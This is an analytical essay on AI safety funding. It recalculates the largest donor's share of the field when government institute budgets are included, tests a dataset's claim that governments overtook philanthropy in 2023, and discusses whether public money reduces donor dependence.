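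The judges will still disagree, and the total depends on how an analyst combines their answers. If three judges give 2%, 10% and 50%, the ordinary average is about 21% and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three multiplied together) is 10%. On $100 million of grants, that is about $21 million or $10 million. Publishing each judge's total beside the average would show how much the figure depends on who was asked.

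## How public money changes the total and the largest donor's share

Coefficient Giving's 57% share of McAleese's 2024 total rests on a denominator with almost no public money in it. If an analyst adds public money and leaves the donor's giving alone, the share becomes

share = C ÷ (T + P),

where C is Coefficient Giving's $63.6 million, T is the published total of $111.2 million and P is the public money that the total left out. An extra $16 million brings the share down to a half, $80 million brings it to a third, and $143 million to a quarter. The British institute alone is big enough to do most of that.

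### 2024 under three scopes

For 2024, a budget of about £50 million is more plausible for the British AI Security Institute than the £66 million a year on its website, which is the easiest figure to find but most likely describes 2025–26. The dataset behind the claim that governments have overtaken the donors, published in July 2026, records the £50 million figure, and at that rate the £100 million announced in 2023 would have lasted until March 2025. Adding the £66 million, or about $85 million at the average 2024 exchange rate of roughly $1.28 to the pound, gives a total of $196.2 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplies 32%.

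Official budgets for the next two years fit this pattern. In the memorandum explaining its Main Estimate to Parliament, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) gave the institute £60 million for 2026–27. That was £9 million less than the year before, which implies £69 million for 2025–26. The £60 million is exactly a quarter of the £240 million in the 2025 spending review, which suggests that the government spread that money over four years, not three. DSIT lists the whole £60 million as research and development, which seems too generous a reading of the Frascati Manual because the institute also does routine testing and advises ministers.

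These figures are budgets. The institute's actual spending in 2024 would be a better input, and the two can differ a lot. According to the National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025), the department as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate that year. How much of that shortfall was the institute's is unclear, but a young organisation that was still hiring could easily have underspent. Coefficient Giving's share is 36% if the institute spent its likely budget of £50 million ($64 million), and 39% if it spent £40 million.

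The American centre belongs in the same scope because it received $10 million in fiscal 2024. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme adds about $2 million for that year, too little to matter here.

The widest scope also includes government grants for trustworthy AI. Estimates for NSF range from $80 million to $120 million a year, so $100 million is a reasonable midpoint. McAleese already counts $10 million for NSF's safety programme, which leaves $90 million to add. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, first with the provisional £66 million for the British institute and then with the revised inputs.

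| Scope | Total | Coefficient Giving's share | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 111.2 | 57% | 9% |
| Provisional: with the British institute at $85m | 196.2 | 32% | 48% |
| Provisional: with trustworthy AI grants as well | 286.2 | 22% | 65% |
| Revised: with the British institute at $64m and the American centre at $10m | 185.2 | 34% | 45% |
| Revised: with trustworthy AI grants as well | 275.2 | 23% | 63% |

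The revision hardly changes the shares, because the American money partly offsets the smaller British figure. The label on the university grants matters much more. Coefficient Giving's share falls below a quarter only under the broad label, which counts privacy and fairness research that the donors' side of the table excludes. If the analyst replaces the $100 million with the $27 million that NSF's computing directorate probably spent on robustness and interpretability, the revised total is $202.2 million and Coefficient Giving's share is 31%. Even the $27 million is probably too high.

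On a consistent definition, Coefficient Giving paid for about a third of AI safety work in 2024 and governments for a little under half. The comparison still mixes two measures, because Coefficient Giving's figure counts the full value of grants when it made them, while the institutes' figures are yearly budgets.

The amount the largest donor gave is also uncertain. The July 2026 dataset uses Coefficient Giving's grants database to put its technical safety grants in 2024 at about $28 million, but also lists the donor's own figure of about $50 million. McAleese's $63.6 million comes from the same database but uses a wider definition. With both institutes included in the total, the three figures give shares of 19%, 29% and 34%. Uncertainty about the donor's grants could therefore cause a larger error in the share than uncertainty about the British budget.

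### The same calculation for 2025

For 2025, the donor total comes from Manifund's bulletin, which lists $566 million from thirteen funders, including $409 million from Coefficient Giving. The bulletin has no row for government funding, so there is no NSF money to subtract to avoid double counting.

The British institute's calendar year consists of a quarter of the 2024–25 budget and three quarters of the 2025–26 one:

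(0.25 × £50m) + (0.75 × £69m) = £64.25m.

That is $85 million at about $1.32 to the pound, roughly the average rate for the year. The provisional figure for 2024 was therefore about the right amount, but assigned to the wrong year. The American centre adds another $10 million. The last column uses $324 million for Coefficient Giving, the lowest defensible figure.

| Scope | Total | Coefficient Giving's share | Share if it gave $324m |
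|---|---|---|---|
| As Manifund lists it | $566m | 72% | 67% |
| With the British and American institutes | $661m | 62% | 56% |
| With $100m of trustworthy AI grants as well | $761m | 54% | 48% |

Public money reduced Coefficient Giving's share of the total much less in 2025 than in 2024. The British institute's budget grew by about a third in dollars, while Coefficient Giving's recorded giving grew more than sixfold. Reducing that share to a third would now take about $660 million of public money, seven times what the two institutes received. ARIA's programme and Canada's institute together add about $22 million, which lowers the share from 62% to 60%.

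The $100 million figure for trustworthy AI is weaker evidence for this total than for the 2024 one, because NSF cancelled many grants during 2025 and nobody has sorted the remaining grants by subject. A lower figure would raise Coefficient Giving's share, as would removing the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving to other causes, which Manifund includes.

Based on funders' plans, Manifund expects AI safety funding to total $1.85 billion in 2026, with Coefficient Giving's share falling from 72% to 54%, mostly because of giving by the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy. Adding the two institutes' budgets, about $93 million at the October exchange rate from Reuters, would lower the share only to 51%. The British institute's extra £120 million, which has no published timetable, is not included.

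### Whether governments overtook the donors in 2023

The claim that governments overtook philanthropy around 2023 is hard to reconcile with the 2025 shares, so how the compiler built the July 2026 dataset matters. The dataset appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post.

The compiler recorded 323 events involving 129 people and organisations, from 2005 to June 2026. Each row gives one fact, with its year, actor, research direction, amount, primary source and the compiler's confidence in it. The compiler wrote scripts to collect the yearly totals for two funds and the counts of research papers, and filled in most of the recent years in several later passes over official pages. The compiler warns that recent years are therefore much better covered than early ones.

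The dataset keeps money in four separate views so that the same dollar doesn't count twice:

- Itemised grants come to $763.6 million in 79 entries. This is the view behind the claim about governments.
- Yearly totals for two donors, one of them Coefficient Giving, show what each gave in a year, whoever received it.
- Venture capital for safety start-ups comes to $268.5 million. Investors expect a return on it, so the compiler never adds it to the grants.
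- Pledges, organisations' budgets and estimates for the whole field stay off the totals altogether, because they overlap with each other and with the grants.

This design is sensible and more careful than most tallies, but several government entries in the first view belong in the fourth. The compiler acknowledges that the British £100 million, ARIA's £59 million and the Canadian and Australian sums are stated programme budgets rather than money already paid out. The eight government lines are listed below.

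| Government line | Amount entered |
|---|---|
| British institute and Alignment Project | $159.0m |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | $74.0m |
| Canada's institute | $36.5m |
| NSF's safety programme | $20.0m |
| Australia's institute | $19.7m |
| US institute | $10.0m |
| DARPA's programme on deceiving AI systems | $10.0m |
| EU AI Office contracts | $9.8m |
| **Total** | **$339.0m** |

That is 44% of the itemised grants. Philanthropic funders supplied $415 million, or 54%, and a fund run by AI companies supplied the rest.

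The dataset also treats its two largest donors differently, counting the Survival and Flourishing Fund's full yearly giving ($144 million for all causes) but only selected grants from Coefficient Giving. McAleese puts Coefficient Giving's average AI safety grant at $1.67 million and its AI safety total at about $336 million. This implies around 200 grants, more than twice the number of entries for all funders in the dataset. Replacing the selected grants ($176.8 million) with Coefficient Giving's yearly totals ($304.5 million) raises the overall sum to $891 million and lowers the governments' share to 38%.

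Those yearly totals stop at 2024 because Coefficient Giving had not published an AI figure for 2025 when the compiler finished. This is the biggest gap in the dataset. Government money seems to dominate a period for which the largest donor's data is partly missing, and adding the low figure of $324 million for 2025 reduces the governments' share to 28%.

#### Two errors in opposite directions

Entering a multi-year budget as a single grant makes government funding look larger, since much of the money remains unspent. ARIA had spent at most £16.9 million of its £59 million by March 2026. But the dataset also makes government funding look smaller by leaving out money that institutes have received since their first announcement. It lists the British institute's yearly budget without adding it to the total, and includes only one of the American centre's three years of funding.

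The next table replaces four of the entries with estimated spending up to March 2026, in millions of dollars at the dataset's exchange rates. The estimates assume that the British institute used up its first £100 million by March 2025 and then spent its full £69 million budget, and that Canada spends C$10 million a year.

| Line | As entered | Estimated spending to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 159 | 211 |
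| ARIA | 74 | 21 |
| Canada | 36.5 | 15 |
| United States | 10 | 25 |
| Other four lines, unchanged | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| **Total** | **339** | **331.5** |

The governments' share of the itemised total is still 44%. The errors nearly cancel by chance, and a different cut-off date would change the balance. Australia's figure should probably be smaller too, because its A$29.9 million covers four years.

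The errors don't cancel within a single year, which matters because the claim about 2023 concerns a single year. The table below compares government money with the main donors' giving, in millions of dollars. The top row counts each government sum in the year it was announced, and the row under it spreads the money over the years when recipients probably spent it. The donor figures are McAleese's for three funds in 2023, the philanthropic lines of his 2024 table, and Manifund's for thirteen funders in 2025.

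| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, by announcement | 145 | 131 | 48 |
| Governments, by estimated spending | 48 | 91 | 123 |
| Main donors | 80 | 88 | 566 |

Governments were well ahead of donors in 2023 and 2024 if money is counted when it is announced. If it is counted when it is spent, governments were behind in 2023, about level in 2024 and far behind in 2025. The $91 million government figure for 2024 includes $10 million for DARPA's robustness programme, and donors are slightly ahead without it. The 2023 government figure depends almost entirely on the British £100 million, and the body spending that money was founded in April, so it can't have spent more than part of it by December.

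The dataset correctly shows that governments quickly became major funders of AI safety. Between 2022 and 2024 they went from paying for almost none of the work to paying for roughly as much as donors did. But they did not overtake philanthropy as early as 2023, and any lead they had was gone by the end of 2025. The donors' 2025 figures are awards, some of which will pay for work in later years, so the gap in work done during 2025 was smaller than the gap in the table. Even so, the donors' $566 million would have to fall by 78% to match the governments' $123 million.

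### Whether a lower share means less dependence

People usually quote the largest donor's share because they worry about what would happen if that donor left or changed its mind. A simple way to put a number on this is the effective number of funders, the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration:

N = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where each s is one funder's share of the total. McAleese's 2024 table gives 2.8. With the British and American institutes, N is 4.0. On this measure, public money made the field noticeably less concentrated.

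However, the calculation treats every dollar as available to everyone, when most of an institute's budget is not. The next table shows who can receive public money and what each group still gets from donors.

| Recipient | Public money | Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Research grants and doctoral places | Pays for many of the groups that specialise in AI safety |
| Institute staff | Salaries and computing | Almost none |
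| Contractors | Fees for testing and research | Little |
| Independent research nonprofits | Grants for particular projects | Most core costs |
| Advocacy groups | Almost none | Nearly everything except members' donations |
| Career training outside universities | Little | Most of the cost |

Nonprofits can apply to several government programmes. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world as eligible for the Alignment Project, subject to checks. The Challenge Fund was also open to nonprofits worldwide, according to SC Media UK, and American nonprofits could apply to NSF's safety programme. Organisations with the right skills can also sell their services to government. DSIT's procurement notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*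 concerns a contract for research on the cyber and autonomous capabilities of AI models.

These schemes don't offer general support. An Alignment Project grant pays for a defined project, usually for two years at most, and the institute normally pays in arrears. A nonprofit with a few months of savings may not be able to wait for the money, and it can't use a project grant to keep its staff between projects. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have made medium-sized and large grants to organisations such as Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned.

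Advocacy groups have even less chance of replacing a donor with a government. Public grants in Britain and the United States generally can't pay for lobbying, and a group that criticises ministers would be unwise to depend on them anyway. Career training is less clear, because a government-funded doctorate is a kind of training. But research councils aren't set up to make grants like the Long-Term Future Fund's AI safety grants, which have a median of about $25,000 and often go to people who want to spend a few months learning the field or moving into it.

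#### The case that public money diversifies the field

Public money makes researchers less dependent on any one donor. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, all of whom could keep working on AI safety if Coefficient Giving closed, as could academics with research council grants. Public funders also use different reviewers, so researchers can still get money for an idea that one donor's staff dislike.

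The dataset itemises $96.7 million for evaluations (tests of what AI models can do and how they behave), nearly all of it since 2024. Governments supply $76 million of that (79%), and Coefficient Giving supplies $1.5 million. The compiler says the field used to rely on one fragile funding channel and now draws on several countries. The figures overstate the change, because the government sums are mostly multi-year announcements and some donors' funding for evaluations is counted as general support. Still, a donor could stop funding evaluations with less damage than in 2022.

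Public money can also help organisations that never receive any. If a government pays for testing, a donor can move its own money to advocacy or training. Grant lists don't show what a donor would have funded otherwise, so it is hard to tell from them whether donors have done this.

#### The case that it leaves recipients as dependent as before

Most of an institute's budget pays for its own work, so it doesn't give a nonprofit a second source of income. An analyst can therefore add only the money that outsiders could apply for. In 2024 that was at most the £4 million (about $5 million) in the institute's Systemic Safety Grants, which lowers Coefficient Giving's share from 57% to 55%. For 2025, the Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project's original £15 million total £24 million, or about $32 million. Counting all of it in that one year lowers the share from 72%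 to 68%. Both calculations overstate the public money available to nonprofits, because universities compete for all three schemes and some of the Alignment Project's money is private.

Funders that look separate may also depend on each other. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Coefficient Giving, so someone with a grant from each was less protected against losing funding than someone with grants from two independent funders.

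A government institute can do little for a nonprofit that loses a donor, as the collapse of the FTX Future Fund shows. In 2022, the dataset records $10.7 million for Redwood Research from Coefficient Giving and $6.6 million from the FTX fund. In 2023, when the FTX fund no longer existed, it records $5.3 million from Coefficient Giving. Redwood's recorded income from the two fell by 69% in the year that the British government announced £100 million for its taskforce. Redwood had other donors, and grants often cover more than one year, so its real loss was probably smaller. But the field's total rose sharply while one of its best-known organisations lost a major funder.

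Governments aren't especially steady funders either. NSF cancelled existing grants in 2025, and the British institute's research budget fell by 13% in 2026–27 before the government promised more. An academic who replaces a donor's grant with a public one is exposed to elections instead of a billionaire's priorities. That may be a better risk, but it doesn't help an organisation that can't get public money.

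The second argument is stronger for independent nonprofits, advocacy groups and training programmes, and the first is stronger for individual researchers, particularly those willing to work in a university or a government. A share of the field's total can't settle either argument, because dependence has to be measured for each recipient. A better measure would be the proportion of each organisation's yearly income that came from its largest funder. Much of the information exists, because American nonprofits report their income in public tax filings and the main donors publish the names of those they fund. The July 2026 dataset can't supply this measure, since recipients appear only in the free text of its entries. Someone would have to use that text to match each grant to an organisation, starting with the groups that public schemes can't fund.
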